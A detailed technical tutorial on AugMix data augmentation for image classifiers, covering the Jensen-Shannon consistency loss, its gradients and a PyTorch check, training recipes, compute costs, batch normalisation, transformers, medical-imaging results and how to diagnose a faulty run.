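Repeated random seeds can also reduce the variety without any visible error. Training programs usually prepare images in several parallel processes, and the code from MIT, MosaicML and timm takes its random numbers from NumPy. MIT warns that before PyTorch 1.9, these processes could all start from the same seed and return to it at the start of every epoch (a full pass through the training set). Every process then drew the same chains and weights, and drew them again in the next epoch. Anyone who trains with an older version needs to give each process its own seed and change it every epoch.

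## Computing the Jensen-Shannon consistency loss

The consistency loss uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence to compare the network's predictions for a clean image and two augmented versions of it. This divergence is based on the older Kullback-Leibler divergence.

### The Kullback-Leibler divergence

The Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL, compares two probability distributions $p$ and $q$ over the same classes:

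$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_{c} p(c)\,\log\frac{p(c)}{q(c)}$$

The sum runs over the classes $c$, and the logarithm is natural, so the result is in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). KL is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

KL has two drawbacks as a consistency loss. First, it depends on the order of the distributions. For $p = (0.8, 0.1, 0.1)$ and $q = (0.4, 0.5, 0.1)$, $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$ is 0.39 but $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$ is 0.53, so using KL requires choosing which prediction comes first. Second, KL has no upper limit. A class $c$ with a probability of 50% under $p$ and one in a million under $q$ adds 6.6 nats to $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$, and this term keeps growing as $q(c)$ approaches zero.

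### The Jensen-Shannon divergence and the training loss

The Jensen-Shannon divergence, or JS, avoids both problems by comparing each prediction with the average of all of them. Let $p_0$ be the prediction for the clean image and $p_1$ and $p_2$ those for the two augmented images. Their mean is $M = (p_0 + p_1 + p_2)/3$, and

$$\mathrm{JS}(p_0; p_1; p_2) = \frac{1}{3}\Bigl(\mathrm{KL}(p_0\,\|\,M) + \mathrm{KL}(p_1\,\|\,M) + \mathrm{KL}(p_2\,\|\,M)\Bigr)$$

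The order of the predictions no longer matters. With $y$ as the correct class, the full training loss for one image is

$$-\log p_0(y) + \lambda\,\mathrm{JS}(p_0; p_1; p_2)$$

The first term is the ordinary cross-entropy on the clean image. In the ImageNet experiments, $\lambda$ is 12.

A second form of JS uses entropy, $H(p) = -\sum_c p(c)\log p(c)$, which measures how uncertain a prediction is. Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally likely. Splitting each logarithm in the KL terms into $\log p_i(c) - \log M(c)$ gives

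$$\mathrm{JS} = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{i}\sum_c p_i(c)\log p_i(c) \;-\; \sum_c M(c)\log M(c) = H(M) - \frac{H(p_0)+H(p_1)+H(p_2)}{3}$$

JS is the entropy of the mean prediction minus the average entropy of the three predictions. It does not penalize uncertainty alone, since three identical predictions give a JS of zero even if each is spread evenly over all the classes.

### A worked example

Suppose there are three classes and the network makes these predictions:

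| Image | Class probabilities | KL from $M$ | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.120 | 0.639 |
| First augmented | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.000 | 0.898 |
| Second augmented | 0.4, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.093 | 0.943 |
| Average | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.071 | 0.827 |

The mean prediction $M$ happens to equal the first augmented prediction, so the KL divergence between them is zero. Averaging the KL divergences of all the predictions from $M$ gives a JS divergence of 0.071 nats. The entropy form gives the same result, since the entropy of $M$ minus the average entropy of the predictions is $0.898 - 0.827 = 0.071$.

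Multiplying by 12 gives 0.85. If class one is correct, the cross-entropy is $-\log 0.8 = 0.22$, and the total loss is 1.08. The consistency term makes up about four fifths of the total, although the network's top prediction changes for only one of the two augmented images.

### What a sampled class reveals

Hendrycks and colleagues use information theory to interpret JS as the average amount of information that a sampled class gives an observer about which prediction it came from. One of the three predictions is picked at random, and the class is drawn according to that prediction's probabilities. The observer knows all three predictions but not which one was picked.

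In the example, each prediction starts with a one in three chance of being the source. If class two is drawn, the chances become 1/9 for the clean image, 3/9 for the first augmented image and 5/9 for the second. Class three leaves the chances unchanged because all three predictions give it 10%. Always guessing the most likely source is correct 47% of the time, compared with 33% without seeing the class.

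If one of three predictions is picked with equal probability, the uncertainty about which one was picked is $\log 3 = 1.10$ nats. Observing a class drawn from that prediction reduces the uncertainty by 0.071 nats on average, or about 6%. When all three predictions are identical, the class provides no information about which one was picked, so JS is zero.

### The upper bound

JS is also bounded above by the logarithm of the number of classes, as Hendrycks and colleagues point out. This follows from the entropy form. The average entropy is never negative, so JS can't exceed $H(M)$, which is at most $\log C$ for $C$ classes.

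With more than three classes, a tighter limit applies. $M$ is the average of the three predictions, so $M(c)$ is at least $p_i(c)/3$ for every prediction and class. The ratio $p_i(c)/M(c)$ is therefore at most 3, so each KL term and their average are at most $\log 3$, or about 1.10 nats. This equals the initial uncertainty about which of the three predictions a class was drawn from, and observing the class cannot remove more uncertainty than that.

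For ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the limit in the paper is 6.91 nats and the tighter one is 1.10. JS reaches 1.10 when each prediction puts all its probability on a different class. With a lambda of 12, the consistency term is therefore at most 13.2 for any image. *Fed-AugMix* (Li, Chen and Zhang, 2024), which applies the method to models trained jointly on many separate devices, repeats the looser limit. That limit is correct, but it is more than six times the largest value JS can reach.

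### What the combined loss enforces

The loss compares only the clean image's prediction with the correct label. The augmented images affect training only through how well their predictions agree with the clean image's prediction and with each other. Ordinary augmentation instead trains on each augmented image with its label. Some later consistency methods combine the two approaches. For example, *Augmentation-induced Consistency Regularization for Classification* (2022) compares two augmented versions of an image and computes the cross-entropy on both.

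JS does not depend on the correct label. If the network predicts (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) for all three versions of an image and the first class is correct, JS is zero. Only the cross-entropy, which is 2.30, penalizes the error.

A network could eliminate the consistency loss by making the same prediction for every photograph, but the cross-entropy loss prevents this. With 1,000 equally common classes, the best constant prediction gives each class a probability of 0.1% and has a cross-entropy of 6.9, far above that of a network that distinguishes the classes.

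The loss compares only the three versions of the same photograph, so it does not directly require two different photographs of dogs to get similar predictions. It also compares only the final class probabilities, so the network's internal representations of the three versions may still differ, even though Hendrycks and colleagues describe the aim as embedding the versions similarly.

### How the loss changes the predictions

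Training adjusts the network along the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with each parameter. The network first produces a raw score for each class, called a logit, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. For the logit $z_i(c)$ of class $c$ in prediction $i$, the gradient of JS is

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{JS}}{\partial z_i(c)} = \frac{p_i(c)}{3}\left(\log\frac{p_i(c)}{M(c)} - \mathrm{KL}(p_i\,\|\,M)\right)$$

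Training lowers a logit when its gradient is positive and raises it when its gradient is negative. In the worked example, the gradient for the class one logit, multiplied by 12, is +0.54 on the clean image and −0.80 on the second augmented image. The consistency loss therefore lowers this logit on the clean image and raises it on the augmented one, which brings the two predictions closer.

The cross-entropy gradient for class one on the clean image has the opposite sign, at −0.20. The two gradients sum to +0.34, so the combined loss pushes the network to be less confident in the correct class on that image. A training step can have a different effect, because all three predictions depend on the same parameters.

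The gradient of the consistency loss shrinks when highly confident predictions disagree. Suppose the network gives class one 99% on the clean image and the first augmented image, but 1% on the second, where it gives class two 99%. JS is then 0.58, eight times as high as in the worked example, but the gradient for class one on the second augmented image is only about a quarter as large. A ruined image that the network confidently misclassifies therefore has limited influence on training, but the loss is also slow to correct the mistake when the image is still recognisable.

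### Checking the gradients in code

Wightman (2020) wrote the `JsdCrossEntropy` class for timm, based on the ImageNet program published with AugMix. The training program passes the clean images and both sets of augmented images to the network as one batch, which roughly triples the computation per step. The class splits the outputs into three equal parts, computes cross-entropy on the clean part only, and adds 12 times JS. This multiplier is named `alpha` in the code, but it is the paper's lambda, not the alpha of the Dirichlet distribution.

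By default, the class also applies label smoothing of 0.1, which takes a tenth of the target probability from the correct class and spreads it evenly over all classes. In the worked example, this raises the cross-entropy from 0.22 to 0.36. Setting `smoothing=0` restores the plain cross-entropy.

The code does not detach any of the three predictions, which would make PyTorch treat them as constants. But it passes each one to PyTorch's `kl_div` as the `target` argument, which usually holds a fixed label. *Consistency Regularization Can Improve Robustness to Label Noise* (2021), which also trains with JS, uses its own version of KL to make sure gradients pass through this argument.

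The precaution makes sense because the whole effect of the consistency loss depends on that path. If the targets were constants, gradients could reach the predictions only through $M$. The gradient of JS with respect to each probability would then be

$$-\frac{1}{3}\sum_i \frac{1}{3}\,\frac{p_i(c)}{M(c)} = -\frac{1}{3}$$

for every class. Since probabilities always sum to one, an equal push on all of them changes nothing, and the gradient for every logit is zero. The program would still print a plausible loss, but the consistency term would have no effect on training. Detaching $M$ instead would be harmless, since its contribution cancels anyway.

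Current versions of PyTorch do pass gradients through the target. A short test with the numbers from the worked example confirms it for any installed version:

```python
import torch
import torch.nn.functional as F

logits = torch.tensor([[0.8, 0.1, 0.1],
                       [0.6, 0.3, 0.1],
                       [0.4, 0.5, 0.1]]).log().requires_grad_()
p = F.softmax(logits, dim=1)
log_m = p.mean(dim=0).clamp(1e-7, 1).log()
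js = sum(F.kl_div(log_m, q, reduction="sum") for q in p) / 3
js.backward()
print(js.item(), logits.grad)
```

The loss should be about 0.071. The gradients should be about 0.045, −0.041 and −0.004 in the first row, practically zero in the second, and −0.066, 0.070 and −0.003 in the third. If all nine are practically zero, the gradients are not passing through the targets.

### Why the code clamps M

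Before taking the logarithm of $M$, the code raises any value below 0.0000001 to that number. Wightman explains in a comment that this keeps KL from exploding. In exact arithmetic, KL couldn't explode because it can't exceed $\log 3$ here. But computers store numbers with limited precision, so a very small probability can become exactly zero. If this happens to the same class in all three predictions, $M$ is also zero for that class, and without the minimum its logarithm would be minus infinity. Multiplying that by a probability of zero gives an undefined result, which can spread to the network's parameters and ruin the training run.

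Otherwise, the clamp hardly changes the loss. It lowers JS by at most 0.00000004 per class, which totals less than 0.00004 for 1,000 classes.

### How many predictions to compare

Hendrycks and colleagues also tried comparing the clean image with only one augmented image, which performed worse. Adding a third augmented image, for four predictions in total, brought only a marginal gain.

An independent reproduction, *Pytorch Implementation of AugMix (ICLR2020)*, reports an average error on CIFAR-100-C of 39.5% with one augmented image and 36.0% with either two or three. The error with one image was barely lower than the 39.7% for AugmentAndMix without any consistency loss.

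One possible reason is that with a single augmented image, the loss depends heavily on chance. In the worked example, comparing the clean prediction with only the first augmented one gives a JS of 0.033, while comparing it with only the second gives 0.107. Using both evens out these differences and also adds a comparison between two augmented images. The reproduction follows the usual AugMix procedure and does not test these explanations separately.

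### Other consistency penalties

Penalising inconsistent predictions predates AugMix. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *Sample Efficiency of Data Augmentation Consistency Regularization*, trace the idea to 2014 work by Bachman, Alsharif and Precup on pseudo-ensembles, which are families of networks made by randomly perturbing one parent network. Zheng and colleagues applied it in 2016 to images with small disturbances. In 2018, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow used it against adversarial examples, which are images deliberately altered to fool a network. They penalised the sum of the squared differences between logits.

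*Consisaug* (2024), a method for detecting polyps in endoscopy images, prefers JS to the ordinary distance between predictions because distance treats all classes equally, whereas irrelevant classes with low probability should have little influence. This is a good argument against measuring distance between logits, since a large change in the logit of a very unlikely class barely affects the probabilities. It doesn't hold for distance between probabilities, because JS is more sensitive to changes in unlikely classes than squared distance is. Moving two percentage points from a class near 50% to one near 2% produces a JS about 13 times as large as moving them to another class near 50%, while the squared distance is the same.

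The most direct comparison of penalties comes from Wang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Learning Robust and Invariant Representations with Alignment Regularization and Data Augmentation*. They trained networks on clean images and one strongly altered version of each, then tested them on several strengths of the same alteration. The alterations were removing fine texture, rotating by up to 60 degrees, and changing the contrast, including colour inversion. An image counted as correct only if the network classified every version of it correctly. On CIFAR-10, the accuracies in per cent were:

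| Penalty | Texture | Rotation | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain augmentation) | 76.5 | 49.0 | 77.7 |
| Sum of absolute differences | 79.1 | 50.7 | 83.1 |
| Squared distance | 79.4 | 51.1 | 83.4 |
| Cosine similarity | 76.8 | 47.0 | 80.7 |
| KL | 75.6 | 46.6 | 79.5 |
| Wasserstein distance | 76.8 | 49.4 | 82.8 |
| Discriminator | 77.3 | 47.7 | 80.8 |

The Wasserstein distance measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. The discriminator is a small extra network that learns to distinguish clean images from altered ones using the main network's outputs.

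Squared distance came first in all three columns, narrowly ahead of absolute differences, and Wang and colleagues recommend it. In the texture test, however, it gave lower accuracy on unaltered images than plain augmentation did (82.0% against 86.3%).

These results are little help in deciding whether AugMix should replace JS, because Wang and colleagues did not test JS. They also applied the penalties to logits, whereas KL and JS compare probability distributions, so the KL row is not a close substitute. They report that penalising the softmax outputs instead gave substantially worse results. In an earlier version of the study, *Squared $\ell_2$ Norm as Consistency Loss for Leveraging Augmented Data* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2020), squared distance gave 95.3% accuracy on rotated handwritten digits when applied to logits and 93.9% when applied to softmax outputs. On digits with altered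 texture, the two were practically equal.

In the earlier version, the network trained with the KL penalty on digits with altered texture had an accuracy of 9.8% in every test, including on unaltered digits. A network that always predicts "zero" would get this score, since 980 of the 10,000 test digits are zeros. Wang and colleagues do not give a cause, but a collapse to constant predictions or a numerical breakdown could explain it.

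The same study reports an mCE of 64.6 on ImageNet-C for its best method, compared with 68.4 for AugMix. But that method also trained on different images, made by removing fine detail from the photographs (a kind of blur) and picking the version with the highest loss at each step. Four of the 15 test corruptions are blurs, so the result does not show that squared distance is a better penalty than JS.

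*Generalized Jensen-Shannon Divergence Loss for Learning with Noisy Labels* (2021) modifies JS instead of replacing it, combining fitting the label and keeping predictions consistent in a single divergence. The loss is meant for datasets with some wrong labels. Networks trained on such data with cross-entropy eventually learn the wrong labels too, and the paper finds that their predictions for the mislabelled images become less consistent as their accuracy falls.

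### Consistency compared with plain augmentation

A simpler alternative to a consistency penalty is to train on the augmented images with their original labels. Yang and colleagues compared the two approaches mathematically, starting with linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of features. They assumed that the augmentation alters some features without changing the correct answer, and that the consistency penalty is strong enough to force identical predictions.

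Suppose there are $d$ features and $N$ training examples, the noise in the answers has variance $\sigma^2$, and the augmentation varies the data in $d_{\text{aug}}$ independent directions. The expected excess errors are

$$\text{consistency: } \frac{(d - d_{\text{aug}})\,\sigma^2}{N} \qquad \text{plain augmentation: } \frac{(d - d_{\text{aug}} + d')\,\sigma^2}{N}$$

where $d'$ lies between 0 and $d_{\text{aug}}$ and depends on the augmentation. With 30 features, 50 examples, a variance of 1 and an augmentation that changes 20 features, consistency gives an error of 0.2. Plain augmentation gives between 0.2 and 0.6. The consistency penalty forces the model to ignore the 20 altered features, so it only has to learn the weights of the other 10. Plain augmentation merely discourages the model from using the altered features, and some noise from them remains.

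Augmentations sometimes change the correct answer slightly. Yang and colleagues show that, in linear regression, a consistency penalty of the right strength handles this better than plain augmentation. With the penalty, error approaches zero as the number of examples grows. Plain augmentation keeps a fixed error because it trains on labels that no longer fit the altered inputs. AugMix also avoids training on such labels, since it uses the label only for the clean image, but the proof does not cover the Jensen-Shannon loss in a deep network.

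Yang and colleagues also tested the idea on a neural network with 10,000 labelled CIFAR-100 images, seven augmented copies of each, and the distance between predictions as the penalty. Accuracy on ordinary test images was 69.4% with plain augmentation and depended on lambda with the consistency penalty:

| Lambda | 0 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 62.8% | 68.6% | 70.6% | 70.5% | 68.7% |

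The consistency method did about one percentage point better at the best settings, but worse when lambda was too low or too high. These values of lambda are not comparable with AugMix's 12, because the penalty is on a different scale. The advantage was larger with one augmented copy per image (70.1% against 67.9%). Increasing the number of copies from three to 15 did not help the consistency method, much as a fourth prediction added little to AugMix.

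Strong augmentation reversed the result. When Yang and colleagues applied ten random transformations in a row to each image, training with the consistency penalty reached 69.0%, compared with 69.7% for plain augmentation. They suspect that so many transformations often changed an image's class, so the penalty pushed the model toward the same prediction for images of different classes. This supports AugMix's use of short chains, which are less likely to change the class.

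The benefit also depends on the network. *How to augment your ViTs?* (Umakantha, Golestaneh and colleagues, 2021) combined AugMix's loss, using a lambda of 12, with several kinds of augmentation on ImageNet. The loss almost always helped a small vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, and in many cases raised its accuracy on corrupted images by close to five percentage points. For ResNet-50, the loss improved accuracy with some augmentations and lowered it with others. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because the runs with the consistency loss used smaller batches to fit the additional images into memory.

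## Running the training: settings, cost and choice of network

AugMix works with an ordinary network and optimiser, so most of its settings come from standard training recipes. Its main drawback is the extra computing time, since each training photograph needs two augmented versions and three predictions.

### The original recipes

On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, Hendrycks and colleagues trained four convolutional networks, which detect local patterns by sliding small filters over an image:

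| Network | Design | Epochs |
|---|---|---|
| All Convolutional Network | convolutions in place of the usual pooling layers | 100 |
| Wide ResNet 40-2 | 40 layers with twice the usual number of channels | 100 |
| DenseNet-BC | 100 layers, with direct links from earlier layers to later ones | 200 |
| ResNeXt-29 | 29 layers, split into 32 parallel paths | 200 |

The learning rate, which sets the size of each parameter update, starts at 0.1 and follows a cosine curve. After $t$ of $T$ epochs it is

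$$\eta_t = 0.05\left(1 + \cos\frac{\pi t}{T}\right)$$

The learning rate falls to 0.05 halfway through the run, 0.015 after three quarters, and almost zero at the end. Training uses stochastic gradient descent with Nesterov momentum, which carries part of each update over into the next. All AugMix settings are the same for both datasets.

Weight decay, which pulls the parameters towards zero, is 0.0005 in the paper for every method except Mixup, which uses 0.0001. But the official code's recommended command for DenseNet sets it to 0.0001, so anyone trying to reproduce the DenseNet result may need to try both values.

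On ImageNet, Hendrycks and colleagues trained ResNet-50 from scratch for 180 epochs. They followed the standard scheme of Goyal and colleagues (2017), in which the learning rate is proportional to the batch size and rises gradually over the first five epochs. The usual rate is 0.1 for a batch of 256 images, so a batch of 1,024 uses a rate of 0.4.

The scheme usually runs for 90 epochs, and the paper mentions 180 only for AugMix and AutoAugment. If the other methods trained for 90, AugMix used six times as much network computation as they did, because it trained for twice as many epochs and processed three versions of each image. AutoAugment*, which also trained for 180 epochs, is therefore a fairer comparison than the standard network.

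### Lambda and the maximum severity

The paper gives no value for lambda, so the official code is the only original source. Umakantha and colleagues report that AugMix used 12, and Wightman made 12 the default in timm's version of the loss.

The paper doesn't give a maximum severity, and the default of 3 in PyTorch and other libraries doesn't come from it. The official code has separate programs for CIFAR and ImageNet, so a reproduction should use the severity and the conversion into degrees and pixels from the program for its dataset.

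A newer alternative is to learn the strength of an augmentation during training. In *Optimizing Data Augmentation through Bayesian Model Selection*, Matymov, Tran and colleagues (2025) learn quantities such as the range of rotation angles together with the network's parameters, which avoids a separate training run for every candidate value. Their theory favours milder augmentation for networks whose predictions react strongly to it.

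### One training step

With the consistency loss on and a batch of 128 photographs, one training step works as follows:

1. The CPU loads the 128 photographs, then crops and flips them.
2. It runs AugmentAndMix twice on each one, which brings the total to 384 images.
3. The program normalises the images and joins them into one batch, with the clean images first, then all the first augmented versions, then all the second ones.
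4. The network processes all 384 images in one forward pass.
5. The program splits the predictions into thirds and computes the cross-entropy and the consistency loss.
6. One backward pass computes the gradients of the combined loss, and the optimiser updates the parameters once.

The GPU does about three times as much work per step as in ordinary training. A run of 100 epochs makes the usual number of updates but sends 300 epochs' worth of images through the network. The finished classifier is as fast as an ordinarily trained one because it processes only one version of each test image.

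Memory use also roughly triples, since the backward pass needs the network's intermediate results for all 384 images. Processing the three versions one after another does not help much, because the divergence depends on all three predictions and the program must still keep the intermediate results for each.

For runs with the consistency loss, Umakantha and colleagues had to cut their batches from 512 photographs to 200 for ResNet-50 and from 400 to 150 for a vision transformer. They also used four GPUs instead of two. Under Goyal's rule, a smaller batch needs a proportionally lower learning rate.

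### GPU cost and CPU cost

The image operations usually run on the CPU. Each augmented image mixes three chains that average two operations each, so it takes six operations on average. Making two augmented versions of each photograph takes 12, or more than 14 million operations per epoch for ImageNet's 1.2 million training images.

The CPU prepares the next batch while the GPU works on the current one, so the slower of the two determines the time per step. Suppose that in ordinary training the GPU needs 100 milliseconds per batch and the CPU needs 80, and that one augmented version of every image takes the CPU another 150. The times in milliseconds are then:

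| | Ordinary training | AugmentAndMix, no loss | Full AugMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU | 100 | 100 | 300 |
| CPU | 80 | 230 | 380 |
| Step time | 100 | 230 | 380 |
| CPU with twice as many cores | 40 | 115 | 190 |
| Step time with twice as many cores | 100 | 115 | 300 |

With the slower CPU, the image operations alone make training take 2.3 times as long. Doubling the number of cores nearly removes this slowdown, but full AugMix still takes three times as long as ordinary training because the GPU now limits the speed.

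In MosaicML's tests, training with AugMix took between 1.1 and 10 times as long, depending on the hardware and the network. Large networks slow down less because the GPU takes longer over each batch, which gives the CPU more time to prepare the next one. These runs did not use the consistency loss, so the extra time came from the image operations, and full AugMix needs twice as many of them. Raising AugMix's width or depth also slowed ResNet-50 training on ImageNet considerably.

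*Pytorch Implementation of AugMix (ICLR2020)*, the independent reproduction on CIFAR-100, lists the duration of five runs of 100 epochs:

| Run | Images through the network, per photograph | Augmented images built, per photograph | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1 | 0 | 30 |
| AugmentAndMix, no loss | 1 | 1 | 50.1 |
| AugMix with one augmented image | 2 | 1 | 49.7 |
| AugMix | 3 | 2 | 100 |
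| AugMix with three augmented images | 4 | 3 | 142.8 |

Training time depends almost entirely on how many augmented images the CPU has to build. Building a second augmented image doubled the training time, while sending a second image through the network added none. The CPU was probably the bottleneck, so a faster GPU would not have shortened these runs much, but more CPU cores might have.

In the reproduction, full AugMix took more than three times as long as ordinary training. Hendrycks and colleagues describe its computational overhead as limited. That is true compared with AutoAugment's search, or with adversarial training, which they say tends to make training about ten times as long.

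### Switching off the loss

The official programs have a `--no-jsd` option that turns off the consistency loss. The network then trains on one augmented version of each photograph with the original label, so the GPU does the same amount of work as in ordinary training. The CPU still builds that version, which takes half the augmentation work of full AugMix.

In the *Pytorch Implementation of AugMix (ICLR2020)*, switching off the consistency loss halved the training time and kept about four fifths of the improvement over the baseline, which had an error of 55.0% on CIFAR-100-C. The official documentation describes the resulting drop in performance as slight.

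MosaicML left the consistency loss out of Composer because it triples the number of images per update. Its ResNet-50 gained about 0.5 percentage points of clean accuracy on ImageNet from AugmentAndMix alone, compared with 1.5 points that Hendrycks and colleagues reported for the full method. The two training recipes differ, so the missing loss may not explain the whole gap.

### Batch normalisation with clean and augmented images

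Most convolutional networks contain batch normalisation layers. During training, such a layer subtracts from each channel of the network's intermediate results the channel's mean over the current batch, divides by its standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. The layer also keeps running averages of the means and variances, which it uses at test time so that one test image does not affect another.

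Two thirds of the images in an AugMix batch are augmented, so they affect the batch normalization statistics more than the clean images do. If a channel averages 1.0 on clean images and 0.7 on augmented ones, its mean over the joint batch is 0.8. Subtracting that mean centres the clean images on 0.2 instead of zero.

This offset is not necessarily a problem, because clean images are normalized with the same statistics during training and at test time, so the later layers can adapt to it. This is no longer true if a program sends the three versions through the network separately. Each version is then normalized with its own mean during training, but with running averages that combine all three at test time.

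The alternative is to give each version its own batch normalisation layers and use only the clean images' layers at test time. timm offers this as split batch normalisation. Hugging Face's *Scripts*, a guide to training with timm, includes a 200-epoch ResNet-50 run that used it with the consistency loss and two RandAugment versions of each image. The network reached 79.04% accuracy on ImageNet, against 78.99% for an earlier AugMix run without the split, a difference the guide does not treat as statistically meaningful. The new network did better on ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-Sketch, but its run also changed the augmentation and erased random patches more often, so the split may not be the reason.

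Merchant, Zoph and Cubuk tested the idea more systematically in *Does Data Augmentation Benefit from Split BatchNorms* (2020). They trained a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 with two copies of each batch, one with strong augmentation and the other with little or none. They tested the network using the batch normalisation layers from the second copy. They averaged the losses on the two copies instead of using a consistency loss.

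With RandAugment as the strong augmentation, leaving the second copy of each image unaltered lowered accuracy by 1.6 percentage points compared with RandAugment alone. Applying ordinary flips and crops to the second copy removed this loss, and adding Cutout raised accuracy from 95.8% to 96.3%. With AugMix as the strong augmentation, the same arrangement raised accuracy from 94.8% to 95.7%.

Most of the gain with RandAugment came from including the mildly altered images. Accuracy was already 96.1% with shared layers, and separating the layers added only 0.2 points. Merchant and colleagues also found that the layers that gave the best accuracy on clean images made the network less robust to corruptions, so shared layers are the sensible default for a network meant to handle corrupted images.

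Adversarial training may be different. *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training* (2022) reports significantly worse results when simple and complex augmentations share batch normalisation layers. Separating either the running statistics or the learned scale and shift was enough to avoid this, whereas Merchant and colleagues gained nothing from separating the statistics alone.

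### How sensitive the results are to the settings

Hendrycks and colleagues tested how sensitive AugMix is to its settings on ImageNet-C. Their baseline used 90 epochs, an alpha of 0.5 and the usual width, depth and number of predictions. Varying such settings did not substantially change the mean corruption error (mCE), which supports their claim that AugMix works without careful tuning.

This baseline differs from the main ImageNet experiment, which ran for 180 epochs, and from the published pseudocode, which sets alpha to 1 by default. The settings described also do not include lambda or the maximum severity. Both could matter more than width or alpha, and Yang and colleagues found that choosing the right multiplier was important for the consistency penalty they tested. Someone with time for only a few tuning runs should probably use them to tune these two settings.

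MosaicML warns that AugMix may reduce accuracy in short training runs and in small networks because it makes the training task harder. A larger network has more capacity to learn the harder task, and a longer run gives it more time to do so.

### Adding Mixup

Adding Mixup to AugMix made the network less robust. For a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10-C, error rose from 11.2% with AugMix alone to 13.3% with both, though this was still much lower than the 22.3% error with Mixup alone.

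Hendrycks and colleagues suggest manifold intrusion as a possible cause, in which more of the blends look like another class. They did not test this explanation, and the result comes from one type of network on small images.

### Vision transformers

Umakantha and colleagues trained ResNet-50 (about 25 million parameters) and the vision transformer ViT-Small (about 22 million) from scratch on ImageNet for 100 epochs, with and without the consistency loss. The loss helped ViT-Small more reliably than ResNet-50.

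Transformers have fewer built-in assumptions about images than convolutional networks. A convolution applies the same filter everywhere, so it responds to a shifted object in much the same way. A transformer has to learn more of this from data, which may be why it benefits more from an explicit penalty for inconsistency. In Umakantha and colleagues' experiments, adding this penalty improved the transformer's results even with ordinary random crops.

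Another difference is that vision transformers normally use layer normalisation, which normalises each image separately, so augmented images can't affect the statistics for clean ones. The study did not test whether this contributed to the result.

The runs with the loss used smaller batches, so over the same number of epochs ResNet-50 made about 2.6 times as many parameter updates as it did without the loss, and ViT-Small about 2.7 times as many. The extra updates could account for part of the benefit, though ResNet-50 had nearly the same increase and did not improve consistently.

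For the transformer, StyleAug combined with the consistency loss did best on both clean and corrupted images, ahead of AugMix. StyleAug redraws a photograph in the colours and textures of another one from the same batch. RandAugment came close on clean images. For ResNet-50, AugMix and RandAugment were the best two augmentations. With a transformer, it therefore makes sense to keep the consistency loss and try augmentations other than AugMix.

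### Starting from a pretrained network

Umakantha and colleagues also tested whether the benefits carry over to new tasks. They took networks trained on ImageNet, replaced the final layer, and trained only the new layer, without augmentation. One task was to identify 37 breeds of cats and dogs, and the other was to classify types of satellite image.

Using the consistency loss during the original training improved accuracy on both tasks for both networks. Among the ResNet-50 versions, the one trained with AugMix did best on the pets and was among the best on the satellite images. A network trained with AugMix can therefore be a good starting point even if the second stage of training does not use AugMix.

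These tests measured accuracy on ordinary images, so they do not show whether robustness to corruptions also carries over. They also left almost all the parameters fixed. Fine-tuning, which continues to train the whole network, could weaken what it learned from AugMix if the new training images are all clean. Testing the network on corrupted images before and after fine-tuning would show whether this happens.

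### Medical images

Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification*, compared AugMix with two variants that also defend against adversarial examples. They used three datasets and trained five networks per method:

| Images | Number | Task | Network | Epochs | Batch size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 6,432 | COVID-19, pneumonia or normal | ResNet-18 | 40 | 32 |
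| Mammograms | 9,173 | breast cancer or not | ResNet-50 | 50 | 5 |
| Lung ultrasound | 3,119 | COVID-19, pneumonia or normal | ResNet-18 | 20 | 256 |

The first variant, RobustAugMix, replaces one of the two augmented images in the consistency loss with an adversarial example. The second, RTDA, does the same and also computes the cross-entropy on the adversarial example instead of the clean image. Both require a lot of computation because finding each adversarial example takes seven steps, each with its own forward and backward pass through the network.

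The study used the Brier score to measure how well the networks coped with changes in contrast. The score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so lower is better. On X-rays with altered contrast, AugMix and a simpler method, which trained on contrast-altered images with their original labels, had the best scores. On mammograms, the simpler method came first and RTDA second, although Martínez-Martínez and colleagues had expected AugMix to match the simpler method. AugMix also lost some performance on unaltered mammograms.

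On ultrasound, AugMix and RobustAugMix handled the contrast shifts better than RTDA, but RTDA was much more robust to attacks. Under the strongest attack, its accuracy stayed above 70%, while RobustAugMix's fell to around 30%. On X-rays under strong attacks, however, plain adversarial training was three to five percentage points more accurate than RTDA.

These results provide little evidence about robustness to unseen damage, because the AugMix networks had already trained on the kind of contrast change used in the test. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues also chose the training settings for the standard network and kept them for all other methods, so AugMix might have done better with different settings, such as longer training.

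The study shows that AugMix's operations need to be reconsidered for each type of image. A contrast operation is useful for medical images because contrast can vary between scanners, and pressing too hard with an ultrasound probe can lower it. Other operations may be riskier. For example, solarize could hide signs of disease in the bright areas of an X-ray.

### Symptoms of a faulty run

Logging the cross-entropy and the consistency loss separately, with the consistency loss recorded before it is multiplied by its weight, makes most errors easier to find. An untrained network usually gives similar predictions for every image. The cross-entropy is then close to the natural logarithm of the number of classes (2.3 for CIFAR-10, 4.6 for CIFAR-100 and 6.9 for ImageNet), and the consistency loss is close to zero. As the network learns to tell images apart, the cross-entropy should fall and the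 consistency loss should rise above zero.

| Symptom | Likely cause and remedy |
|---|---|
| The consistency loss stays at zero while the cross-entropy falls | The three versions are identical. Save a few as image files and check that the augmentation runs and that the severity is not too low. |
| The consistency loss stays near zero and the cross-entropy stays at its starting value | The network gives the same prediction for every image. Try a lower learning rate or a longer warm-up, then a lower lambda. |
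| The consistency loss exceeds 1.10 | This is impossible for three predictions with natural logarithms. Look for a missing division by three or a logarithm to base 2. |
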